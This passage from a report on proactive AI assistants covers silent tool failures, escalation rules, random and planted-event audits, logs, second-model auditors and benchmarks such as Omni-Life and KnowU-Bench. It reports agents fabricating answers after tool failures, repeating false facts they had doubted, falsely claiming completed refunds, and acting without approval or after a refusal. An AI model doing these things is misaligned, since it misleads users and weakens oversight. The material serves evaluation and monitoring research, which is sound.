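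Wu also acknowledges that the 70% estimate may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study leaves out failures that nobody had found by June, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be well over 60 days. The frequencies therefore don't apply to other assistants.

These mechanisms probably occur in other systems too, because other developers describe similar ones. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model rejected one of the settings in every request, and the software discarded the error. Every task failed after a single call to the model, but the run finished with a log that looked normal. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes two processes that updated the same conversation at once. One overwrote the other's changes, so parts of the conversation vanished from the model's input while the server reported success on every request. *When Passing Tests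 Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests, across 1,030 runs of coding agents on security-related tasks.

### Errors with and without a warning

A tool here is a program that an agent calls to search a mailbox, read a calendar or change a record. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool goes wrong. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 tasks in simulated systems, including travel booking and messaging, in a total of 1,920 trials.

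In most trials, the software introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected the name of a setting. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there was a fault, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

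| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

In the last row, agents reported a problem in about a quarter of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% in the row above are probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real error. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate when the value was wrong, they actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

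Instructing models to check the result of every call did not help. One pair of models noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Models designed to reason at length noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families, by about nine percentage points.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports that reasoning helps, though it makes a different comparison. When the same agents could not reason before acting, the share of faulty runs that ended in a made-up answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Both results can be true, because a little reasoning may be better than none even if a specialised reasoning model brings no further improvement.

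Kraishan's measure is imperfect because it misses agents that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it. The models tested were also not the strongest of late 2026. But the gap between explicit errors and wrong values is large, and other experiments support the same conclusion. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that whether agents invent an answer depends mainly on whether the tool signals its failure. None of the nine agent frameworks audited for that paper specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

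### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

An assistant that hasn't noticed a result is wrong stays confident in it, so it won't ask a person unless its escalation threshold makes it ask about nearly everything. Suppose an assistant notices 59% of wrong values and asks about half of those. The owner then hears about roughly 30% of all the wrong values. Even if the assistant asked about every wrong value it noticed, the owner would not hear about the other 41%.

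Agents are especially likely to accept incomplete data. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. Across four models, 38.3% of the runs with truncated data ended in a made-up answer, compared with 15.3% of those in which the tool denied access. An instruction never to invent values reduced made-up answers overall, but with truncated data, where the agents did not detect that anything was missing, their share rose slightly, from 38% to 40%.

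An inbox assistant could easily meet this fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research databases that programs can query. Eleven of them accepted at least one plausible mistake in a request without reporting an error, often by ignoring a misspelt filter. Of the 14 that could be tested for page size, six returned fewer records than requested, also without reporting an error. A mail server that behaved this way might return 50 of the 60 emails that arrived over a long weekend, and the supplier's email could be among the missing ten.

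An assistant may also notice a problem and not mention it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced facts in search results with plausible false ones. The 14 models repeated the false fact in 68% of cases on average. Some questioned it and even stated the correct answer in their reasoning, but still gave the user the false one without a warning.

Dip and colleagues found similar behaviour when they warned agents that a count had failed a consistency check. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs with the warning, hardly fewer than the 74.0% without it. Telling the models they could answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, the warning alone cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but the model also became less accurate when nothing was wrong.

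The most reliable method, which reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, was to have the software withhold any count that failed a check. The software checks a count by requesting related counts. For example, the number of emails with attachments and the number without them should add up to the total number of emails. If they don't, the server has returned a wrong count, and the software withholds the result.

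But the agents rarely recovered the correct number, and in about 96% of faulty runs they said they couldn't determine it. On six new types of fault, the software still let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, because some faults keep the sums consistent. An inbox assistant would also have to turn "cannot be determined" into an attention request, or the owner would know no more than before.

### Checking silent decisions at random

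Since the assistant won't report what it hasn't noticed, the owner could check some of its silent decisions. Suppose the owner picks 300 of them at random and finds no missed escalation. If the true share of misses is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 decisions, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the silent decisions are misses. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

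That result provides almost no information about recall, because only 1% of the emails need the owner. If the assistant stays silent about 190 emails a day and 1% of those are misses, it misses 1.9 of the two emails a day that matter, so its recall could be as low as 5%. An assistant that never contacted anyone would pass this audit about one time in 20.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the owner would have to check about 2,850 silent decisions and find no miss. That is 15 days of mail, and checking it at 12 seconds an email would take nine and a half hours. Even an assistant with 95% recall would have only a 22% chance of passing this check, because that many silent decisions would contain 1.5 misses on average.

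### Planting test events

It is much more efficient to create test emails that need the owner's attention and count how many the assistant reports. If it reports 30 out of 30, the approximation 3/*n* gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share it misses. If it reports 29 out of 30, the limit is about 15%. This avoids spending time on newsletters, because every test email is of the kind that matters, which makes up 1% of the owner's email.

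A test could be an email from an outside address that gives new bank details for an invented supplier. It should arrive by the same route as ordinary mail, at an unpredictable time, and nothing in its text should mark it as a test. A separate program keeps the list of tests and raises an alarm if no request reaches the owner's phone within, say, an hour. The account number should be one that cannot receive money, in case the assistant tries to send a payment.

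A test that covers every step from the mail server to the phone would have caught two errors that a test of only the model's email classification would have missed. OpenClaw discarded a supplier's warning because it was under 300 characters, and the default setting sent alerts nowhere.

Wu also tested the checks themselves by introducing deliberate faults. In one case, Wu introduced a violation that a new check should have caught, but the check passed. It turned out that 67 checks had been running empty code, some for months, and passing every time.

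The 10% limit applies to real emails only if the planted ones resemble them. An owner who plants only bank changes won't learn how the assistant handles conference invitations. Owners also can't plant kinds of problems they haven't thought of, and Wu found that 12 of 15 incidents were of kinds the checks hadn't covered. It helps to copy past misses, have a colleague write some of the tests, and include awkward formats such as scanned letters. Earlier results are of little use after the model or its instructions change.

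Tests also take up the owner's attention. Answering 30 test requests at two minutes each takes an hour. A program could intercept most of them just before delivery, as long as it lets a few through to check that delivery works.

### Checking the riskiest silences

The owner can still learn from real emails by choosing which silent decisions to check. Suppose ten of the 190 silent decisions each day concern money, deadlines or unfamiliar senders, and these ten contain 80% of the misses. With 95% recall, an owner who checks ten silent decisions a day at random will find a miss about twice a year. Checking the ten risky ones instead takes the same two minutes and will find a miss about every 12 days.

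This is called risk-weighted sampling. It overlooks misses in categories nobody considered risky, and adding one random email a day from the other 180 would find such a miss only about every 25 years. A company with 10,000 users could find about one a day if each user made the same daily check on their own email. A single owner would do better to rely on planted events and to add a category whenever a miss turns up by accident.

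A program could also rank silent decisions by how suspicious they look. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on a related error, in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't, such as telling an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani trained a simple program to recognise patterns of words in conversations containing these false claims. Given one false claim and one genuine success from unfamiliar tasks, the program rated the false claim as more suspicious about 83% of the time. The best of five language models did so 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

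The paper also reports that people reviewing the most suspicious 10% of cases would find 72% of false claims with the simple program and 13% with the best language model. This comparison is unfair because the paper's figures imply that nearly half of the models' test cases were false claims, compared with about 7% of the program's. In the models' test, even a perfect ranking could have found only about a fifth of the false claims by flagging 10% of the cases.

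This problem doesn't affect the 83% and 64% figures, so a simple program may still be the better choice. But its score dropped to about 69% when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. It also needs examples of past errors, and the owner of one inbox has hardly any. Choosing categories by hand is a more practical way to start.

### Logs that record what happened

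All these audits need a record of what the assistant did on each run. Useful entries include the mail server's count of emails received, the number the assistant read, its decision on each one, and whether each request reached the owner's phone. The software can then check that the totals agree. If 60 emails arrived and the log contains decisions on 50, the software should tell the owner about the other ten.

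The software should write the log itself, because a model's account of its work may be false. But ordinary code can also record things that didn't happen. In one of Wu's incidents, a weekly review failed to get a response from the model and filled the report with leftover headings. The code still recorded the model as the report's author, because it entered the same value every time. After changing a supplier's record, the software should read the record back and log what it finds.

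A log must also record "could not open the mailbox" differently from "no new email". Wu's longest silent failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external drive. The computer's security settings prevented scheduled programs from using the drive and also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing. The diagnosis recorded this empty result as normal.

Complete totals don't reveal a bad decision. If the assistant files the supplier's email without telling anyone, the log will record that accurately. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives an example of another error the totals wouldn't reveal, in which a tool returns a plausible amount but attaches it to the wrong shop. Someone has to compare the entry with the original document to find it.

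### Delayed sending and undo

A delay gives the owner time to find an error before it does harm. Many email programs can hold a message briefly after the user presses "send", and an assistant could do the same with its own messages. But a ten-minute delay works only if the owner looks at the message in those ten minutes and recognises the error. If the owner looks at 20% of held messages in time and catches 30% of the errors in them, the delay stops 6% of errors.

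Linking the delay to a time when the owner is likely to look would be better. The assistant could list its outgoing messages in the five o'clock digest and send them at six. Urgent replies couldn't wait that long. When a supplier's account changes, the firm could notify the supplier using the supplier's old contact details, then wait two working days before making the first payment to the new account.

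For reversible actions such as archiving an email, undo is usually better than delay. The undo period should be longer than errors typically take to discover. If a trash folder keeps emails for 30 days, the owner can't recover an email deleted by mistake 60 days ago. The owner should also try restoring something now and then, because backups can fail too, as one did in Wu's 60-day incident.

### "Still running" signals and separate alarms

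An assistant that runs every half hour can send a signal to a separate program after each run, so that its owner can tell a crash from a day with nothing to report. If the program receives no signal for, say, an hour and a half, which is three missed runs, it alerts the owner. The owner doesn't see the 48 signals sent on a normal day.

The signal should come at the end of the run and include evidence of real work, such as the number of emails read. A program that reports only that it is switched on may have been failing for days. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* recommends setting a minimum number of calls to the model for each task, which would have revealed the run that always stopped after one call.

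Even a good "still running" signal would not have revealed the heartbeat file that muted Wu's assistant, because the model was running and producing replies. Only a check on whether messages reached the owner could have revealed the problem. These signals therefore work best alongside planted test events, which are less frequent but also check delivery.

The alarm must not depend on the part that has failed. Wu describes a nine-hour outage of the gateway, the program that connects the assistant to its chat apps. There were three safeguards, and each failed separately:

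- A quiet-hours filter blocked alerts on both channels, including the one meant for emergencies.
- A program that monitored the gateway wrote a warning in its log but didn't alert anyone.
- The restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

Wu now requires an alert about the gateway to travel by a route that the gateway can't interrupt. For the inbox assistant, an alert about the mail connection should therefore not go out by email, and an alert about the computer should come from a different computer. A text message from an outside monitoring service would meet both requirements.

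The monitoring program can fail too. One of Wu's crashed on an invalid character and stayed off for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. It now updates a file regularly, and another job checks the file's age. More monitors would only create more parts that could fail. A simpler safeguard is a digest that arrives at five every day, even when it contains only "48 runs, 203 emails read, nothing for you". An owner who is used to it might notice when it doesn't come.

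### A second model as auditor

No owner would want to read every email the assistant stayed silent about, but a second model could. Wu added a model that reviews the previous day's output, and it found several real faults, including an invented claim. It also found two bugs in itself. One was that it saw only part of some texts and wrongly reported that the assistant had cut them short.

An auditor that reads the same material as the assistant may make the same mistakes. Dip and colleagues measured this by varying whether a judge model could see the results of the software's consistency checks, and whether its verdict was only advice or caused the software to block the answer. The table shows the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer.

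| | Judge advises | Judge's verdict blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the checks | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge can see the checks | 71.2% | 6.1% |

To stop errors, the judge needed both independent evidence and the power to block the agent. Without the evidence, it could not detect a plausible wrong number.

Kaynar and colleagues tested an auditor that combined a stronger model with checks written in code. It reduced made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was incomplete. The auditor started work only after an error appeared, and incomplete data produced none, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs.

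An auditor that checks how an assistant handles an inbox should run on a schedule and fetch the emails directly from the mail server, not from the assistant's summaries. It should also see records the assistant didn't consult, such as the supplier's earlier invoices. If the auditor uses a model from a different company, it may have different weaknesses from the assistant's, but the two could still share some. A fraudulent email, or instructions hidden in it, could deceive both.

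Suppose the assistant misses 10% of important emails and the auditor, tested separately, catches 80% of important emails. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% get past both. If the auditor catches only 20% of the emails the assistant missed, 8% get past both. The owner should therefore test the auditor on emails the assistant has missed, and mix in ordinary ones to see how many needless requests the auditor adds.

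## Testing an escalation rule

Owners can plant test emails and check a sample of the assistant's silent decisions only once it is handling their mail. A developer choosing between two escalation rules needs to compare them before then, by testing both on the same events. Most such tests so far are for assistants that watch video or operate a phone, and the tests' scores are easy to misread.

### ProactiveBench and the false-alarm figure

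ProactiveBench, from 2024, is an early example. Fu and colleagues used its 233 test clips for PRISM. The clips are event streams, or step-by-step records of what people did. Labels mark whether the person needed help at a given point and whether they would have accepted an offer.

PRISM's "false-alarm" figure is the share of offers that were wrong, regardless of how many offers there were. An assistant that made one offer all week and got it wrong would score 100%, while one that made 1,000 offers a day, 200 of them wrong, would score 20%. A developer therefore can't use the figure to work out how often the assistant would disturb someone in a quiet hour.

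PRISM's false-alarm figure also depends on how many of the clips call for help. If half of them do, a recall of 99% and a false-alarm figure of 23% would mean that PRISM speaks up in about 29% of the clips where it should stay silent. At that rate, an inbox assistant would send 58 needless requests a day about the 198 unimportant emails, and only about 3% of its requests would be needed. A developer should look for the number of needless messages per hour or per day, which many newer tests include.

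### Matching messages to moments

Newer tests also check timing. For each event that calls for a message, annotators mark the window of time in which a message would be useful. Software then pairs messages with windows, using each message and each window at most once and making as many pairs as possible.

Suppose the owner has to hear about the conference between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. on Tuesday, and about the bank details between 10 a.m. on Tuesday and 11 a.m. on Friday. The assistant sends four messages:

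| Message | Sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | Tuesday 10:30 | Match |
| Parcel notice | Tuesday 12:00 | False alarm, no window |
| Conference invitation again | Tuesday 14:30 | False alarm, window already taken |
| New bank details | Friday 12:30 | False alarm, and the event counts as missed |

That makes one match, three false alarms and one missed event, so precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 33%. Without one-to-one matching, an assistant could raise its score by repeating itself. The message about the bank details is accurate, but it came after the payment went out at noon. It counts as a false alarm because it took up the owner's attention, and the event counts as missed because the message came too late to help.

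Early messages fail too. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model trained to decide when to speak. On 250 questions about when to first respond to a video, the model was on time for 143, early for 71, late for 10 and silent for 26. A correct second response couldn't make up for an early first one.

Fixed windows suit a video of someone about to trip, but they are crude for email, where a message about the conference might still be useful at 5:05 p.m. Yang and colleagues also used an alternative called PAUC, which gives partial credit for incomplete answers and more credit for earlier ones. On this scale from 0 to 1, a system that never speaks scores 0.25. When the systems had only a general role to follow, GPT-6 scored 0.26, barely better than silence, and the paper's own system, ProAgent, scored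 0.51.

### Omni-Life: help and silence in daily life

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch and listen continuously. In 290 of its 400 videos, the assistant should help at one or more points, for a total of 555 points. In the other 110, it should stay silent throughout. Some videos come in pairs with nearly the same events. For example, a hazard remains in one video, but somebody else deals with it in the other. An assistant can't pass both by reacting to the type of scene.

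A response counts only if it starts inside the window and a language model judges its content correct. For a video to count as fully correct, the assistant must handle every event and say nothing else.

| | Events handled correctly and on time | Silent videos without a response | Help videos fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of four) | 62.3% | 91.8% | 53.1% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 4.5% |
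| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 3.8% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

MOSS-VL had the most fully correct videos of the 12 systems tested. Gander was almost perfect at staying silent because it hardly ever spoke, and JoyAI caught the most events because it spoke in every video. No system was fully correct on any video that called for help more than once. The human scores suggest that some windows are debatable or very hard to hit, so 100% may not be a realistic target.

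Slow responses explain only a small part of the failures. In one video, MOSS-VL reported that a lift door had opened, but did so about two and a half seconds after the response window closed. When Hong and colleagues extended every window by ten seconds, no system gained more than six percentage points, and all stayed below 24%.

Gemini chose the right content 78% of the time on multiple-choice questions about the same videos. An assistant can therefore choose the right content when asked and still fail to offer it unprompted. A developer who tests an inbox assistant by showing it one email at a time and asking "Does this need the owner?" may similarly overestimate how well it will flag emails unprompted.

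When the software repeated the full instruction to Gemini every five seconds, the share of events Gemini handled rose from 3.4% to 20.5%, but its unwanted responses also rose, from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of video that called for silence. At those rates, unwanted responses over eight quiet hours would rise from about 270 to 2,500. OpenClaw's heartbeat also repeats its instructions at every run, so a developer should measure needless requests again after changing how often the heartbeat runs.

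### MemoProBench: when the reason lies in the past

An assistant often needs to remember something to know that a message is worth sending. For example, new bank details look suspicious only when compared with the old ones. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemoProBench, a test that combines 800 clips from wearable cameras with invented records of each wearer's past year. In the paper's example, someone finishes the last bottle of sparkling water at home, then walks past some in a shop the next day. On average, the relevant memory makes up about 0.2% of the record.

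Each of the 800 clips has one window for a message. The assistant passes only if it sends exactly one message, the content is right, and it arrives inside the window or up to two seconds after it. The best ordinary system, Claude Sonnet 5 with a search tool for the record, passed 15% of clips. GPT-5.3-Chat, given as much of the record as it could read, sent the right message at the right time in 84% of clips, but it passed none because it kept sending messages.

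To find out what was going wrong, Zeng and colleagues supplied the right memory, the right moment, or both, in 150 of the clips:

| GPT-5.3-Chat: clips passed | Memory supplied only inside the window | Model chooses the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Right memory supplied | 96% | 38% |
| Memory found by search | 15.3% | 8% |

The 96% is an upper limit, since the appearance of the memory signals when to speak. The 38% is less impressive than it looks because the windows last about a third of the clip on average, so a single correct message sent at a random moment would pass about a third of the time. In an inbox, where a window can be one hour in a week, guessing the moment would almost never work.

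Zeng and colleagues then built a system with a separate step, called a gate, that decides whether a memory is worth an interruption before the main model sees it. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the system passed 37.5% of the clips, and 42.4% after further training. In another 150 clips, they had removed the relevant memory, so the assistant should have said nothing. The model spoke in 77% of these clips with ordinary search and 15% with the new system. At the lower rate, an assistant handling 200 unimportant emails a day would still send its owner 30 needless requests.

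### From clips to a working day

ProAgent uses one model to decide when to speak and another to write the message. Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 videos in two ways. In one version, they gave the system a specific question, such as what was happening with a white car. In the other, they gave it only a standing role, such as helping a driver understand the traffic. The second version is closer to a standing instruction for an inbox.

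When given the specific question, ProAgent made 0.04 responses a minute that matched no window, compared with 0.18 when given the standing role. The table shows standing-role rates multiplied by 480, the number of minutes in an eight-hour day.

| Standing role only | Unmatched responses a minute | In eight hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispider | 0.05 | 24 | 1.1% |
| ProAgent | 0.18 | 86 | 33.5% |
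| ProAgent with an untrained timing model | 0.62 | 298 | 28.7% |
| GPT-6 | 1.32 | 634 | 25.7% |
| LiveStar-8B | 7.65 | 3,672 | 32.0% |

ProAgent and LiveStar have similar F1 scores, but LiveStar would make about 43 times as many unmatched responses. LiveStar responds unusually often, though. Compared with its own untrained version, ProAgent made about 70% fewer unmatched responses. It would still make 86 in a day, or one every five or six minutes, which few people would put up with. Dispider made fewer but was nearly useless.

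F1 here measures only timing, so a false statement inside the window counts as a match. A separate score measured whether the responses in each window gave all the essential information. On average, ProAgent's responses did so for only 12% of the reference answers.

The eight-hour figures are rough. Yang and colleagues chose the videos for their content, so more may happen in them than in ordinary life. In an ordinary hour, an assistant might say less, or it might keep commenting when nothing is happening. The published rates are also averages over clips, so one stray response in a 30-second clip counts as two a minute. And the annotators didn't mark every moment when help would have been useful, so some unmatched responses may have been welcome.

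The largest models' weak scores don't transfer directly to email either. When GPT-6 had only a standing role, it took about 20 seconds on average to begin a response, compared with about one second for ProAgent. A warning about a car would come too late after such a delay, but a warning about a payment on Friday would still be useful.

### Speaking up and asking permission

The video tests mainly require the assistant to decide when to speak, while DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment tested when a model hands over a decision it has already been given. An inbox assistant has to notice the supplier's email without being asked and also recognise that it is not allowed to change the record on its own. It could pass both kinds of test separately and still fail at this, for instance by spotting the email promptly and then updating the record itself.

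*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It runs on a simulated Android phone and includes 64 tasks in which nobody tells the agent what to do. The agent sees the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past actions. It may act, propose an action and wait for an answer, or stay silent. If the user refuses, it has to stop. In the same situation, the right choice can differ among the four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. For example, arriving at the office in the morning may be a reason to order coffee for one of them but not another.

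The test distinguishes three errors of judgement: doing nothing when the user's routine calls for action (false passivity), acting when it doesn't (unwarranted intervention), and carrying on after a refusal. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, 60% were unwarranted interventions, 20% were false passivity, 5% were violations of a refusal, and 15% were mistakes in operating the phone. These percentages are consistent with a total of 20 failures. If that is the total, the 5% is a single incident, which is weak evidence of how well Claude respects refusals.

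A single success rate doesn't show how often a model acts when it should. Qwen3.5-397B acted in only 32% of the cases that called for it, compared with 71% for Claude. Yet it succeeded in 56% of the harder unprompted tasks, slightly more than Claude's 53%, because it was good at staying silent when no action was needed.

KnowU-Bench still leaves out much of what a test of an inbox assistant would need. Its instructions tell the agent to judge for itself which tasks require consent, and the right answer depends largely on the user's habits, even though doing something habitually doesn't give an agent permission to do it. The simulated user also answers every request with a clear yes or no, so the test can't show what an agent does when its user is asleep.

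### Who marks the answers

Language models grade much of this work because people would take too long to read thousands of messages. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic scores with the average ratings of four experts on 26 runs. Scores that combined fixed rules with a model's judgement were closer to the experts' ratings than scores from fixed rules alone. But 26 runs are too few to reveal rare mistakes. In the PRISM tests, human experts judged slightly more offers to be wrong than the model judges did.

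A judge may also lack information. Omni-Life's judge reads the assistant's response and a reference answer but doesn't see the video, so it can't detect errors in the reference. If a developer uses the same judge to train an assistant and to test it, the score may rise without any real improvement. Zeng and colleagues used one judge for both. They point out that training left the share of clips with a correct, timely message almost unchanged, at 54%, and mainly reduced early and repeated messages, which the software checks against the clock. That is reassuring about their result, though scores from a different judge would have been better evidence.

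For an inbox, the software can check most things without a judge, including when a request went out, whether it was a repeat, and whether the assistant changed a record without approval. The test needs a model as a judge mainly to decide whether a request contained the right facts. The owner could grade 100 requests independently and see how often the model agrees.

### A fuller test for the inbox assistant

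A better test would start with four weeks of the owner's past email, including nights, weekends and holidays. That is 5,600 messages, of which 56 needed the owner. The software replays them at their original times to an assistant that can't send anything or reach the real accounts. It runs the assistant every 30 minutes, 1,344 times in all, and most of those runs should end without the assistant asking the owner anything.

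Before the replay, the owner marks which messages needed their input, the latest time a request would have been useful, what the assistant was allowed to do alone, and how much harm a failure would have done. A second person marks a sample of the messages independently. If the two disagree about one message in ten, small differences between assistants are not evidence that one is better.

The developer should replay the four weeks twice. The first replay uses the original mail, so the base rate is realistic and the number of needless requests is a realistic estimate. This replay alone can't measure recall precisely, because it includes only 56 important emails. An assistant that catches 50 of them has a measured recall of 89%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 95%.

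The second replay adds planted emergencies, and the developer uses it only to measure what the assistant misses. Some should come in pairs, as in Omni-Life. In one version, the conference organiser is waiting for an answer, and in the other, a colleague has already declined on the owner's behalf. A few emergencies should arrive on the same day, and others at three in the morning.

The test also needs requests that nobody answers. The software could leave a third of the assistant's requests unanswered for eight hours, never answer some and refuse others. It then checks whether the bank details stay unchanged, whether the conference draft expires at the deadline, and whether the assistant sends the same question 16 times overnight.

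Real people then have to answer the requests, since a simulated user can't show how carefully a busy person reads. They should be doing other work and receive requests as often as the assistant would send them in normal use, and some of the proposals should be wrong. An assistant that sends 12 requests a day may get less careful answers than one that sends four, so the developer has to measure the reviewer miss rate separately for each.

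Finally, the developer adds everything up in one unit, such as minutes of the owner's time:

total cost = requests × time per request + missed emails × loss per miss + wrong actions × loss per action.

Suppose a person spends two minutes answering a request, loses an hour on average to a missed email, and loses ten hours to a wrong action. Assistant A has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and assistant B has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In the test with real people, A's reviewers approve three wrong actions over the four weeks and B's approve one.

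| Cost over four weeks, in minutes | Assistant A | Assistant B | Never asks or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 330 × 2 = 660 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 0 |
| Missed emails | 3 × 60 = 180 | 11 × 60 = 660 | 56 × 60 = 3,360 |
| Wrong actions approved | 3 × 600 = 1,800 | 1 × 600 = 600 | 0 |
| Total | 2,640 | 1,460 | 3,360 |

If the developer had assumed perfect reviewers, the totals would have been 840 for A and 860 for B, and A would have looked slightly better. With real reviewers, B's total is a little over half of A's.

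The result depends on the penalty, in minutes, assigned to each error, so the owner should set the penalties before seeing any scores, and the developer should then vary them. In this example, B remains better until the penalty for a missed email reaches about three and a half hours. The developer should also report the worst single error, because one stolen payment can add as many minutes to the total as a few dozen parcel notices. An assistant that changes bank details without approval should fail the test whatever its total.

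### A staged rollout

Even a good replay uses old mail, and the owner's correspondents will write new things. The safest way to start on live mail is to let the assistant decide but not act, and to extend its powers gradually:

1. *Log only.* The assistant reads each email and records what it would have done, with its estimated probability of being right. It sends nothing and changes nothing. The owner handles the mail as before.
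2. *Daily digest.* The assistant lists what it considers important at five o'clock. The owner still reads the inbox.
3. *Requests and drafts.* It may interrupt the owner and propose actions, but every action needs approval.
4. *Limited actions.* It may carry out one reversible kind of action alone, such as archiving newsletters, then another.

Unlike dismissals, the log-only stage also provides feedback on emails where the assistant chose to stay silent, because the owner deals with every email without knowing the assistant's choice. If the log contains a probability for every email, the developer can also calculate how many requests a different threshold would have produced, without waiting another month.

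The owner's behaviour isn't a perfect standard for judging the rule, since the owner may also fall for the fraudulent email or overlook an invitation. Someone else should therefore check the emails about money and deadlines. This stage also doesn't show how the owner would react to interruptions or how carefully they would check proposals. Both have to be measured in the third stage.

The software must also treat a logged request as if the assistant had sent it. Otherwise the assistant will find the same unanswered email on its next run and log the request again, up to 48 times a day. Its memory of what it has already said matters a lot. When Zeng and colleagues hid their system's earlier messages from it, the share of clips it passed fell from 37% to 8%.

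The owner should decide in advance what the assistant has to achieve to move up a stage. For example, it might have to average no more than two needless requests a day for four weeks and report at least 29 of 30 planted emails. Before letting the assistant confirm meetings alone, the owner could require 300 logged confirmations in a row that match the owner's own decisions, which would put the error rate below about 1%. At ten confirmations a day, this takes a month. Changes to bank details are too rare for such a test, so they should still require approval.

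A new model may ask far more or less often than the old one, so after each update the developer should rerun the replay and return the assistant to log-only mode for a few days. If the assistant takes an action it had no permission to take, the software should immediately revoke its ability to act until the owner restores it.
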